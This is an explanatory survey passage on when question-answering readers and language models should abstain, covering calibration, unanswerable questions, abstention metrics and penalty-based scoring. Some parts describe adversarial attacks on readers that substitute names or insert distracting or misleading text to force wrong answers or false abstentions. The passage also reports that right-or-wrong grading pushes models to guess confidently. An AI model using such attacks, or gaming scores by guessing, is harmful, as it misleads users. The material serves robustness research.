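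Welbl and colleagues' program searched for such cases automatically. It replaced names in a question with others of the same type, up to six times, stopping if the reader gave its original answer with a higher probability than before. With the largest search, it succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that the reader had answered. Some altered questions were ungrammatical or still had the same correct answer, but 84 of the 100 that the researchers checked were valid, which suggests a true rate of about 46%. Training on unanswerable questions helps. With a small search, the program succeeded on 34% of questions for a v2 reader, which had this training, and 70% for a v1 reader, which did not.

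A threshold on the answer's probability cannot fix this. The wrong answer to the altered question has a higher probability than the right answer to the original, so any threshold that blocks the wrong answer also blocks the right one.

Welbl and colleagues instead tried two kinds of training. One added randomly altered questions labelled "no answer", and the other added altered questions that the search had found fooled the reader.

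| Training on SQuAD 2.0 | Successful attacks | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| Random altered questions | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| Altered questions found by search | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 |

Random alterations were the better defence, but they lowered scores on answerable questions by 4.9 points, the same as Tran and Kretchmar's method, while raising scores on unanswerable ones by a similar amount. This drop did not occur on NewsQA, where random alterations reduced successful attacks from 37.3% to 20.8% and F1 rose by half a point on both kinds of question.

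This defence also helped a little against misleading sentences, raising F1 under AddOneSent from 74.9 to 76.5. Welbl and colleagues did not test whether it makes the reader abstain wrongly more often under a negation attack. It might, because it teaches the reader to treat one mismatched name as a reason to abstain.

### Defences from 2026

Recent work has tried training on the attack itself, removing the added text, and warning the user about it. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tried training on the attack with ELECTRA, another pretrained language model. They mixed examples from AddSent, a harsher attack than AddOneSent, into the training data at a ratio of one to four. Exact match under AddSent rose from 68.9 to 88.4, and to 89.9 with an extra training objective meant to reduce confusion between names. Exact match on ordinary SQuAD questions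 rose from 85.5 to 90.7.

These numbers probably overstate the protection. The reader was trained on the same kind of attack used in the test, and AddSent's questions come from SQuAD's development set, so part of the gain could come from familiar questions. The experiment also used only answerable questions and a reader that always answers, so it could not measure false abstentions.

*EXCISE* (2026) describes a method for finding and blocking a distracting sentence when a language model answers multiple-choice medical questions. The method ranks the sentences by their influence on the answer, checks whether the top one fits the rest of the case, and blocks it if it does not. Accuracy rose by 16.7 to 22.8 points on questions with a distractor and fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points on questions without one. The method recovered 71% to 81% of the answers that a distractor had changed, compared with 90%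 to 94% when the researchers specified which sentence to block. It was less reliable when the distractor described a relative's medical history, perhaps because that resembles the patient's own. The tests measured wrong choices rather than abstentions, but blocking the sentence should in principle also undo a false abstention, since the remaining text contains the answer.

In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) let the system abstain but have it report why. A small classifier first checks the retrieved documents for conflicting, negated or otherwise misleading text. If it finds any, the system stops and reports it. Otherwise, a language model either answers or reports that the evidence is missing. Won and colleagues trained the classifier only on documents that contradict the right answer, but also tested it on the other two kinds.

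By their definition, a "distracted" set of documents always includes one that answers the question, and rejecting the set counts as correct, although it would count as a false abstention on SQuAD. An attacker can therefore still suppress an answer, but an operator who sees the warning knows to filter the documents and try again, whereas a plain "no answer" would suggest searching for new ones.

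## Is an unanswerable question the same as one the model would get wrong?

A reader may need to abstain even when the passage contains the answer, because it could copy the wrong span. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) distinguishes this problem from the one in SQuAD 2.0, where no reader can answer the unanswerable questions from the passage. In selective prediction, a particular reader answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold, to avoid giving answers that are probably wrong. Kamath and colleagues found that confidence scores could predict a reader's mistakes fairly well and still be almost useless for spotting unanswerable questions.

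### Two reasons to abstain

A model can fail on an answerable question. In an example from *Towards Confident Machine Reading Comprehension* (Chakravarti and Sil, 2021), someone searched for the minimum ratio of water to cement for a workable concrete mix. According to the passage, cement needs about 0.35 pounds of water per pound to harden, but such a mix may not blend thoroughly, and ratios of 0.45 to 0.60 are more usual. A strong model answered "0.35" with a score of 0.81. A careful person could find a better answer in the passage, so the only reason to abstain is that this model would get it wrong.

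*Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (Clark and Gardner, 2017) describes a case where the paragraph didn't contain the answer and the reader also got the question wrong. For the question "Who was Warsz?", the reader returned Maria Skłodowska-Curie from a paragraph about Warsaw that mentioned her as one of the most famous people born there. A different paragraph identifies Warsz as a medieval nobleman. The reader found that answer too, but gave it a lower score.

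A reader can also be right without support from the passage. In an example from Joren and colleagues, a text states only that Bob's mother was born in New York. This does not establish where Bob was born, but a reader that returns "New York" could still be correct. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 TriviaQA questions on which their system had withheld a correct answer, and in 25% of them the paragraph did not contain enough evidence to answer the question. On HotpotQA, the correct answer was the only plausible span in the passage in 65% of such cases, which suggests that the reader had guessed it. Selective prediction counts these abstentions as errors, but a user who wants supported answers would probably prefer them.

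SQuAD 2.0 scores any answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, so a perfect predictor of the mistakes made by a model that must always answer would also flag every unanswerable question. It was therefore reasonable to hope that an ordinary confidence score could both predict mistakes and detect unanswerable questions.

### Three measures of confidence

Kamath and colleagues wanted to imitate a deployed system, whose users ask some questions like those in its training data and some that are different. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA or NewsQA. All the questions were officially answerable. The model's exact match was 81% on SQuAD but averaged 39% on the other datasets, ranging from 18% on SearchQA to 48% on TriviaQA. If it answered every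 question, it would be right about 60% of the time.

They then measured coverage, the share of questions the system answered, at the threshold where 80% of its answers were correct. They compared three kinds of confidence score.

The simplest measure of the model's confidence is the probability it gives to the most likely span. The probabilities of all the spans in the passage add up to 1.

Another method uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Kamath and colleagues left it on, ran the reader 30 times on each question, and averaged the answer's probability across the runs. If three runs gave 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the confidence would be 0.6. They also tried using the variance of these probabilities, treating lower variance as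 higher confidence. Either version takes 30 times as much computation as a single run and requires access to the model's internals.

The third method trains a calibrator, a separate small model that predicts whether the reader's answer is right:

1. Run the reader on 1,600 SQuAD questions that it did not see in training and 1,600 questions from another dataset, and mark each answer right or wrong.
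2. Describe each case with seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities.
3. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right.
4. For a new question, use the forest's estimated probability of a right answer as the confidence.

The other dataset in step 1 was never the unfamiliar one in the test, so the calibrator could learn how the reader behaves on unfamiliar text in general, but not on the unfamiliar test dataset. The results below are averages over all 20 pairings of the five datasets.

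| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, with the reader also trained on 2,000 questions from another dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Dropout, variance | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Dropout, average | 57.5% | 29.6% |
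| Calibrator with dropout features | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Best possible | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The reader's accuracy determines the best possible figures. If a score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the reader could give all its right answers, covering about 59.9% of the questions, and then add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the answers given. It would then answer 59.9 / 0.8, or 74.9%, of the questions.

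Out of 1,000 questions, the calibrator without dropout answered 79 more than using the top probability did, about 63 of them correctly. Most of this gain was possible without a second dataset, since a calibrator trained only on SQuAD answered 53.7% of the questions. Averaging over dropout runs did slightly better than the plain calibrator but took much more computation. The variance across runs did badly, perhaps because a reader can give an answer the same low probability in every run.

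### Overconfidence on unfamiliar text

The top probability falls short because the same value corresponds to different accuracy on different datasets. When it was 0.6, the reader was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on the other datasets, so it was underconfident on SQuAD and overconfident elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues attributed the underconfidence to a difference between SQuAD's training and test data, since each question has one reference answer in training but several accepted answers in testing. When they accepted only one answer in testing, the probabilities on SQuAD roughly matched the reader's accuracy, but the reader remained overconfident on the other datasets.

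Selective prediction depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so overconfidence alone would not matter much. If a reader were overconfident by the same amount everywhere, a developer could fully compensate by raising the threshold. The problem arises when the two kinds of data are mixed. A SQuAD answer with a score of 0.6 is much more likely to be correct than an answer from another dataset with the same score, but a single threshold accepts or rejects both. As expected, the calibrator's advantage over the top probability almost disappeared when the test questions were all from SQuAD or all from an unfamiliar dataset.

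The calibrator only partly solved the problem. At 80% overall accuracy, unfamiliar questions made up 38% of the questions selected for answering by top probability and 32% of those selected by the calibrator. Accuracy on these unfamiliar questions was similar, at 58% and 60%. Someone who asked only unfamiliar questions would therefore find that about four in ten answers from either system were wrong, despite the 80% overall accuracy.

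Abstaining on everything unfamiliar would be worse, because the reader model gets a fair number of unfamiliar questions right. When Kamath and colleagues trained a detector to recognise text from outside SQuAD and used its output as the confidence score, coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 37.9%.

The calibrator may work partly by detecting which dataset a question comes from. Removing passage length from its features lowered coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%, while removing the top probability lowered it only to 55.5%. Longer passages contain more candidate answers, which is a good reason to be less confident, but passage length also differs greatly between datasets. The second dataset helped most when it resembled the one in the test. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use text from web pages, each helped with the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA's multi-step questions.

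Later studies disagree somewhat about how much a calibrator adds. In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) gave their calibrator the QA model's internal representation of the question and passage, and a second one made after translating the passage into another language and back. They trained it on SQuAD and Natural Questions and tested it on four other datasets. Coverage at 80% accuracy was 45.9% with the top probability, 51.5% with the features from the 2020 study (including dropout) and 57.6% with the new features.

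In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) compared dropout, several calibrators and another training method on 17 datasets. None consistently beat the top probability by much. This does not really contradict the 2020 result, because they trained their calibrators only on familiar data and tested each dataset separately, a setting where Kamath and colleagues had also found little difference. But a developer should not expect a calibrator to help without some unfamiliar examples to train it on.

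### The same scores on SQuAD 2.0

All the questions so far had answers. To test whether the same confidence scores could detect unanswerable questions, Kamath and colleagues ran their v1 reader on 4,000 development questions from SQuAD 2.0. They predicted that a question was unanswerable whenever the reader's confidence was below a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the highest exact match.

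| System | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Always abstaining | 48.9 |
| Top probability with a threshold | 53.1 |
| Calibrator with a threshold | 54.0 |

The real gain may be smaller, since always abstaining scores 50.1 on the full development set, although a random sample of 4,000 questions could produce 48.9 by chance. Tran and colleagues later trained a v2 reader of the same size, which scored about 75 F1 on the development set. F1 is somewhat more generous than exact match, but that can't explain a gap of about 20 points.

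A gain of a few points over always abstaining shows that the v1 reader's confidence is slightly lower, on the whole, when the answer is missing. If its confidence were equally high on answerable and unanswerable questions, and the two kinds were equally common, any threshold would let through one unanswerable question for each answerable one. The reader would lose a point on each unanswerable question and gain at most a point on each answerable one, so no threshold could beat always abstaining.

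Kamath and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether training on unanswerable questions makes it easier to tell which of a reader's answers are wrong. They trained a reader on SQuAD 2.0 and repeated the main experiment. The area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all thresholds (lower is better), went from 18.47 to 18.38 with the calibrator and from 20.54 to 20.81 with the top probability. Both changes are negligible. However, the main experiment used only questions with official answers, so the new reader had little chance to use what it had learned. The same training should help a great deal on a mixture that includes unanswerable questions.

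They concluded that recognising unanswerable questions is "a very different task" from knowing when to abstain on unfamiliar data. Adding a confidence threshold to a v1 reader will reduce its mistakes on answerable questions, but the reader will still be poor at recognising when an answer is missing. A v2 reader under forced answering is easier to fix, because the developer can use its no-answer score again.

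### Why the top probability misses a missing answer

Clark and Gardner saw the same weakness three years earlier, when they ran a reader on several paragraphs and kept the answer with the highest score. One of the two causes they suggested is that a reader trained only on paragraphs containing an answer learns to pick the span most related to the question. When asked how many tree species are in the rainforest, their reader returned "1,160,000" with high confidence, from a sentence about the rainforest's area in square miles.

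The other cause is that the softmax compares the spans only with each other. If every span fits the question badly but one fits less badly than the rest, that span still gets a high probability. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) adds a trainable "no answer" score to the same comparison, a remedy much like BERT's. The example below shows the difference this score makes for a passage with two candidate spans and, for simplicity, one score per span.

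| Scores of the two spans | Top probability, spans only | Top probability, with a "no answer" score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 2 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| −3 and −8 | 0.993 | 0.047 |

The two passages look equally promising without the extra score. Adding it gives the second passage a low probability because its scores are low, so a threshold would make the reader abstain.

Training only on answerable questions does nothing to lower span scores when the answer is missing, so Clark and Gardner added paragraphs without answers to their training data. They tried a "no answer" score and, separately, a softmax over several paragraphs from the same document. With the shared softmax, a high score in the wrong paragraph lowers the probability of the right answer, so training reduces that score.

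### When one score can cover both reasons

The 2020 result applies to readers and calibrators not trained on unanswerable questions. When they are trained on such questions, one confidence score can cover both reasons to abstain. Chakravarti and Sil trained a reader on 90% of SQuAD 2.0's training questions and ran it on the other 10%. They used the results to train a second model to predict whether each response was right, counting "no answer" as the right response to an unanswerable question. The second model's inputs included the reader's no-answer score and the probabilities of the reader's best spans.

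They also included a measure of how well the question's words fit the answer. They treated the reader's own answer as correct and calculated how strongly a small change to each question word would affect the training loss. The words with the strongest effect tended to have the least support in the passage. One question asked what government structure the Aztec and Inca had in common, but the passage described only the Inca. The reader answered "absolute monarchy" with a score of 0.94, which the second model lowered to 0.41. It also lowered the score of the wrong answer about concrete from 0.81 to 0.19.

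The table shows F1 at the best threshold and the probability that a right response gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one (random scores would give 50%).

| Test data | F1, reader alone | F1, with second model | Right scored above wrong, reader alone | Right scored above wrong, with second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| Natural Questions | 62.0 | 68.2 | 55.4% | 65.9% |

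Neither model had trained on Natural Questions. The reader's own score was little better than guessing on that dataset, so the benefit was greatest on unfamiliar data, as in the 2020 study. On SQuAD 2.0, the second model ranked responses better, but F1 fell slightly, by an amount that was not statistically significant. When Chakravarti and Sil trained both models on Natural Questions instead, F1 for short answers did not improve either (60.1 against 59.8).

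Work on questions about images supports the same conclusion, though with less evidence. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) noted that the method of Kamath and colleagues had failed on unanswerable questions, which are an important part of the difficult cases in visual question answering. They trained a model to predict an answer's accuracy from internal representations of the image, the question and the answer. In one of their examples, this model abstained on a question that did not make sense for the image, while relying on the top probability let a wrong answer through. They did not measure how often this happened.

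### The same distinction in language models

Experiments with language models suggest that training on realistic unanswerable examples matters even if a developer calibrates the scores afterwards. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether a SQuAD 2.0 passage supports an answer. One version learned from unanswerable questions with their real passages, and the other from the same questions with the passages deleted. The researchers then calibrated both versions on the same labelled examples with real passages.

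The classifiers trained on real passages were still better at ranking answerable questions above unanswerable ones. With Qwen2.5 7B, they ranked a random pair correctly 94.7% of the time, against 92.3% for the others. With Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 93.4% and 90.4%. Moving the threshold cannot close this gap, because it does not change the ranking. The gap is small compared with the one on v1 readers, probably because both versions had learned from questions labelled unanswerable. Some other classifier designs did slightly better with the passages deleted.

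A classifier's threshold may also need adjusting for each new source of text. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found a pattern in two language models' internal states that separated answerable from unanswerable questions on four datasets. The pattern transferred fairly well between datasets, but the best threshold differed.

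Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, directly tested the distinction between unanswerable questions and ones a model would get wrong, using questions without passages. Five language models answered questions that had definite answers and others that did not, such as philosophical ones. Classifiers based on the models' confidence in their answers ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64% to 84% of the time, but an answerable question above an unanswerable one only 54% to 67% of the time. Classifiers based on the models' internal states ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones 97% to 99% of the time. Much of that came from the wording of the questions, since a classifier given only the words reached 87%. On questions with false premises that people had really asked online, the classifiers based on internal states reached only 69% to 73%, but those based on confidence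 still did worse, at 50% to 58%.

Language models can also answer from memory, so they may be right even when the passage lacks the answer. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right on 35% to 62% of questions whose texts lacked enough information, and wrong on some questions whose texts had enough. Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. To decide when to abstain, they combined the model's confidence with a label for whether the text was sufficient, which generally worked as well as or better than confidence alone.

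## How should a reader that may abstain be scored?

A reader can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions, so anyone comparing two readers that abstain has to decide how much credit to give an abstention. Any single score over all the questions includes such a decision. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, illustrate this with one system that answers only 5% of its questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

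| Score | Value of an abstention | System answering 5% | System answering 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions (accuracy) | Same as a wrong answer | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions (lower is better) | Same as a right answer | 0.05% | 8% |
| Accuracy minus the share of wrong answers | Halfway between | 4.9% | 64% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | None (abstentions drop out) | 99% | 90% |

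Each system wins on two of the four scores, but none of the scores shows which system is better at choosing when to abstain. The system that answers 80% of questions might also be 99% accurate on its most confident 5%, in which case it only has a more lenient threshold. A system can also reduce its wrong answers without any judgement. If this one withheld half of its answers at random, the share of all questions it answered wrongly would fall from 8% to about 4%, while its accuracy on answered questions would stay at about 90%.

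SQuAD 2.0's rule combines the first two rows by scoring an abstention as correct if the question is unanswerable and as incorrect if it is answerable.

### c@1

Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, wanted the value of an abstention to depend on how good the system is. Their measure, c@1, treats unanswered questions as if the system had got some of them right, at the same rate as it did over the whole test:

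c@1 = (1/n) × (k + (k/n) × u)

Here n is the number of questions, k the number of right answers and u the number of questions left unanswered. A system that answers everything gets its ordinary accuracy, and one that answers nothing gets 0.

Their example comes from a 2009 competition with 500 questions. Two systems answered 237 and 236 questions correctly, so both had an accuracy of 0.47. But the first left 107 questions unanswered and got 156 wrong, while the second answered every question and got 264 wrong. Their c@1 scores were 0.58 and 0.47.

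Peñas and Rodrigo also considered and rejected other values for an abstention. If it counted as a right answer, a system that never answered would get full marks. If it always counted as half a right answer, good and bad systems would earn the same reward for abstaining. If its value were the accuracy on answered questions, a system could score 100% by answering only one question it was sure of.

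However, weaker systems can raise their expected c@1 with less certain guesses, although their wrong answers do just as much harm. The formula implies that one more answer raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above k / (n + u − 1). This threshold is 237/606, or 39%, for the system with 237 right answers, and about 20% for a system with half as many right answers and the same number of abstentions. The measure also assumes that every question has one right answer, so it cannot be applied to SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions.

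### A risk-coverage curve from ten questions

The alternative is to report coverage and risk separately. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) cites papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 as among the earliest on classifiers that can decline to classify. It named the conflict between risk and coverage the risk-coverage trade-off. Much of the paper is about how many cases a classifier can cover if it must never make a mistake. For some kinds of data, even a simple linear classifier would have to reject every case.

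In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to modern networks and described a classifier's performance by its risk-coverage curve, which plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The table shows how risk and coverage change for a made-up reader on ten answerable questions, listed in order of the reader's confidence.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Wrong answers so far | Risk |
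|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.94 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.91 | Wrong | 30% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 0.85 | Right | 40% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 0.80 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 0.72 | Right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 0.61 | Right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 0.48 | Wrong | 80% | 2 | 25.0% |
| 0.35 | Right | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 0.20 | Wrong | 100% | 3 | 30.0% |

Each row shows the result of setting the threshold just low enough to include that answer, and the last row is forced answering. With a perfect confidence score, all three wrong answers would be at the bottom, and the risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. The risk at full coverage would still be 30%, because a forced reader's risk doesn't depend on its confidence.

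### Area under the curve

The curve is usually summarized by the area under it, where lower is better. On a finite test, this area is the average of the risks at each step, by the formula in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026). The ten risks above add up to 1.865, so the area is 0.187. With a perfect confidence score, it would be 0.065.

This average gives every threshold the same weight, including those that few people would use, such as one at which the reader answers only one question in ten. An error near the top also raises the risk at every later step, and the increase is largest when there are few other answers. The wrong answer with a confidence of 0.91 adds 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/10, or 1.43, to the sum of 1.865, so it accounts for 77% of the area. The wrong answer at the bottom adds only 0.1.

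*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls this weighting excessive and replaces the risk at each step with wrong answers as a share of all questions, answered or not. The average for the ten questions is then 0.12. An error on the most confident answer would count 10 times as much as one on the least confident, compared with 29 times under the ordinary area. The ordinary area's exact weights are a by-product of the averaging, though someone who needs extremely reliable answers may want confident mistakes to count heavily.

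The text-retrieval competition TREC faced the same problem in 2002. It had question-answering systems rank their answers by confidence, then averaged the share of right answers among the first one, the first two and so on. That score is exactly 1 minus the area, or 0.813 for the ten questions. Peñas and Rodrigo note that the top-ranked answers determined nearly all of the score, and that TREC replaced it with plain accuracy in the following campaigns.

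### Coverage at a fixed risk

A developer who can tolerate a certain error rate may prefer to know how many questions the reader can answer without exceeding it. The made-up reader can answer 70% of the questions if at most 20% of its answers may be wrong, or even 15%, but only 20% of the questions if the limit is 10%. The one confident mistake causes the whole drop, and this measure can easily jump in the same way on a small test. It also doesn't show how the reader would do under any other limit.

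Kamath and colleagues' coverage at 80% accuracy is a measure of this kind. It uses the answer key to find the threshold, whereas a deployed reader needs one in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method chooses it from a separate labelled sample:

1. Sort the sample by confidence and pick a candidate threshold.
2. Count the wrong answers above it, and calculate the highest true risk that is still reasonably compatible with that count.
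3. Search for the most lenient threshold at which this upper limit stays below the target.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a network that was wrong on 6.5% of them when it had to classify every one. With a target error rate of 2% and about 5,000 labelled images, the network classified 84.7% of new images and was wrong on 1.5% of those.

Ten questions are far too few for this. With one wrong answer out of seven, the true risk could be as high as 52% at a 95% confidence level, and correcting for trying several thresholds would raise that limit. The guarantee also holds only if new questions resemble the labelled sample, which they don't when users ask unfamiliar questions. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, reports the area as well as the coverage at several target risks,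 and checks whether the actual risk stayed within each target.

### Risk at matched coverage

Some systems learn when to abstain during training and have no threshold to adjust, so they produce a single point instead of a curve. To compare such a system with one that has a threshold, Zhang and colleagues adjust the threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then compare their risks.

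Suppose such a system answers five of the ten questions and gets one wrong, for a risk of 20%. The made-up reader, with a threshold of 0.3, answers nine and gets two wrong, for a risk of 22%. But when it gives only its five most confident answers, it also gets one wrong, so the other system's risk was lower only because it answered fewer questions.

The result applies only to that level of coverage. It also doesn't show why one system has a lower risk, since the system may give better answers or be better at choosing which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate these two causes by tracking which of the original model's answers each method corrected, made wrong or withheld.

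### Why to report unanswerable questions separately

All ten questions in the example had answers. Coverage is harder to interpret when some questions have none, because a perfect reader would abstain on those and its coverage would stay below 100%. Two readers can also have the same coverage and risk for different reasons, as in the following example with eight answerable questions and two unanswerable ones.

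| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right answers | 6 | 6 |
| Answerable: wrong answers | 1 | 0 |
| Answerable: false abstentions | 1 | 2 |
| Unanswerable: abstentions | 2 | 1 |
| Unanswerable: answers | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Risk | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 exact match | 80% | 70% |

Reader A misread one passage, and Reader B returned an answer that its passage did not support. Training on more unanswerable questions might help B but would do little for A. A gets the higher overall score on SQuAD 2.0, but that score doesn't show whether the difference comes from answerable or unanswerable questions. It can also hide large changes that cancel out, as it did for Tran and Kretchmar's retrained readers. With separate figures for the two kinds of question, a developer can calculate the overall score for any other mix, as in the break-even calculation for forced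 answering.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, go further and separate the two reasons for abstaining, insufficient evidence and low confidence, in the system's output. Their system checks scientific claims against evidence and concludes that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. A confidence threshold can then withhold any of these verdicts, including "not enough information". That verdict is a claim about the evidence and can be right or wrong, whereas withholding a verdict makes no claim. If a span-copying reader can abstain only by returning nothing, its users can't tell which reason applies.

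### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use plain accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason models still state falsehoods with confidence instead of admitting that they don't know.

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. However unsure the model is, its best guess has some chance of being right, so guessing always has the higher expected score.

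Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies on a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

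The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the claim about developers is less certain because other pressures also affect what they build. Still, accuracy can clearly favour the model that makes more mistakes. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the reworked version of the paper, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without passages. The c@1 scores in the last column are calculated from their figures.

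| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer | c@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 0.22 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its accuracy above o4-mini's, but for every 100 questions it gained fewer than 6 right answers and added 56 wrong ones.

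SQuAD 1.1 creates the same incentive, and SQuAD 2.0 only partly removes it. Suppose a reader scored under SQuAD 2.0 correctly estimates a 5% chance that the passage holds no answer and a 10% chance that its best span is right. Abstaining would earn 0.05 points on average and answering 0.10, so the reader would score higher by returning a span that has a 90% chance of being wrong.

Rewards used in training can have the same effect. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training language models to reason with right-or-wrong rewards often makes their confidence less accurate and increases wrong answers on other kinds of problem. It proposes having the model state its confidence and adding a penalty to the reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average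 penalty is 0.57 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.3. The expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right, and each user can decide how much confidence is enough to accept an answer.

### Stated confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but adding a confidence target t to each question, with instructions to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

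This penalty makes t the break-even point. An answer with a probability p of being right earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3 and 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) A target of 0 gives ordinary accuracy. Some human exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

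The ranking of two systems can depend on the target. For every 100 questions, the system that answers 80% gets 72 right and 8 wrong, and the system that answers 5% gets 4.95 right and 0.05 wrong. They score 64 and 4.9 with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, but 0 and 4.5 with a penalty of 9. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 8.4, which corresponds to a target of 0.89. A penalty therefore still puts a value on abstention, but that value is explicit, and a model given the target can adjust to it.

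A span-copying reader cannot follow such an instruction, but its developer can do so by using labelled questions to choose a threshold for each target. The developer would then score the reader on the test with the matching penalty.

The *Nature* version tests whether stated targets would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows the average score per question with and without this check.

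| Model | No penalty, not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under plain accuracy, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer who wants a high rank has a reason to leave it out. A penalty reverses this even if the model isn't told about it. All four models scored higher when told the penalty, so they can adjust their behaviour to some extent, but not nearly enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that always abstains.

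### Objections to stated targets

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that better models will not eliminate the problem because accuracy cannot reach 100% in real use. Some questions are ambiguous or depend on unavailable information. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since they still gain from it when the search finds nothing, just as a reader does when given the wrong passage.

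Another option is to keep accuracy as the score and publish separate tests for false statements. Such tests already exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they have little influence when far more benchmarks reward guessing.

More seriously, people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question, so a model could follow stated targets perfectly and still guess too often in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without stated targets are more realistic in this respect. In principle, a test could score each answer by the harm a mistake would do in its context, but people would have to agree on those harms. A stated target at least makes the grading clear, even if the target is arbitrary.

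They also accept that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. A model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, and some mistakes are much worse than others. This matters less for a reader that can only copy a span or return nothing. However, F1 gives partial credit for imprecise spans, and a penalty scheme would need a rule for scoring them.

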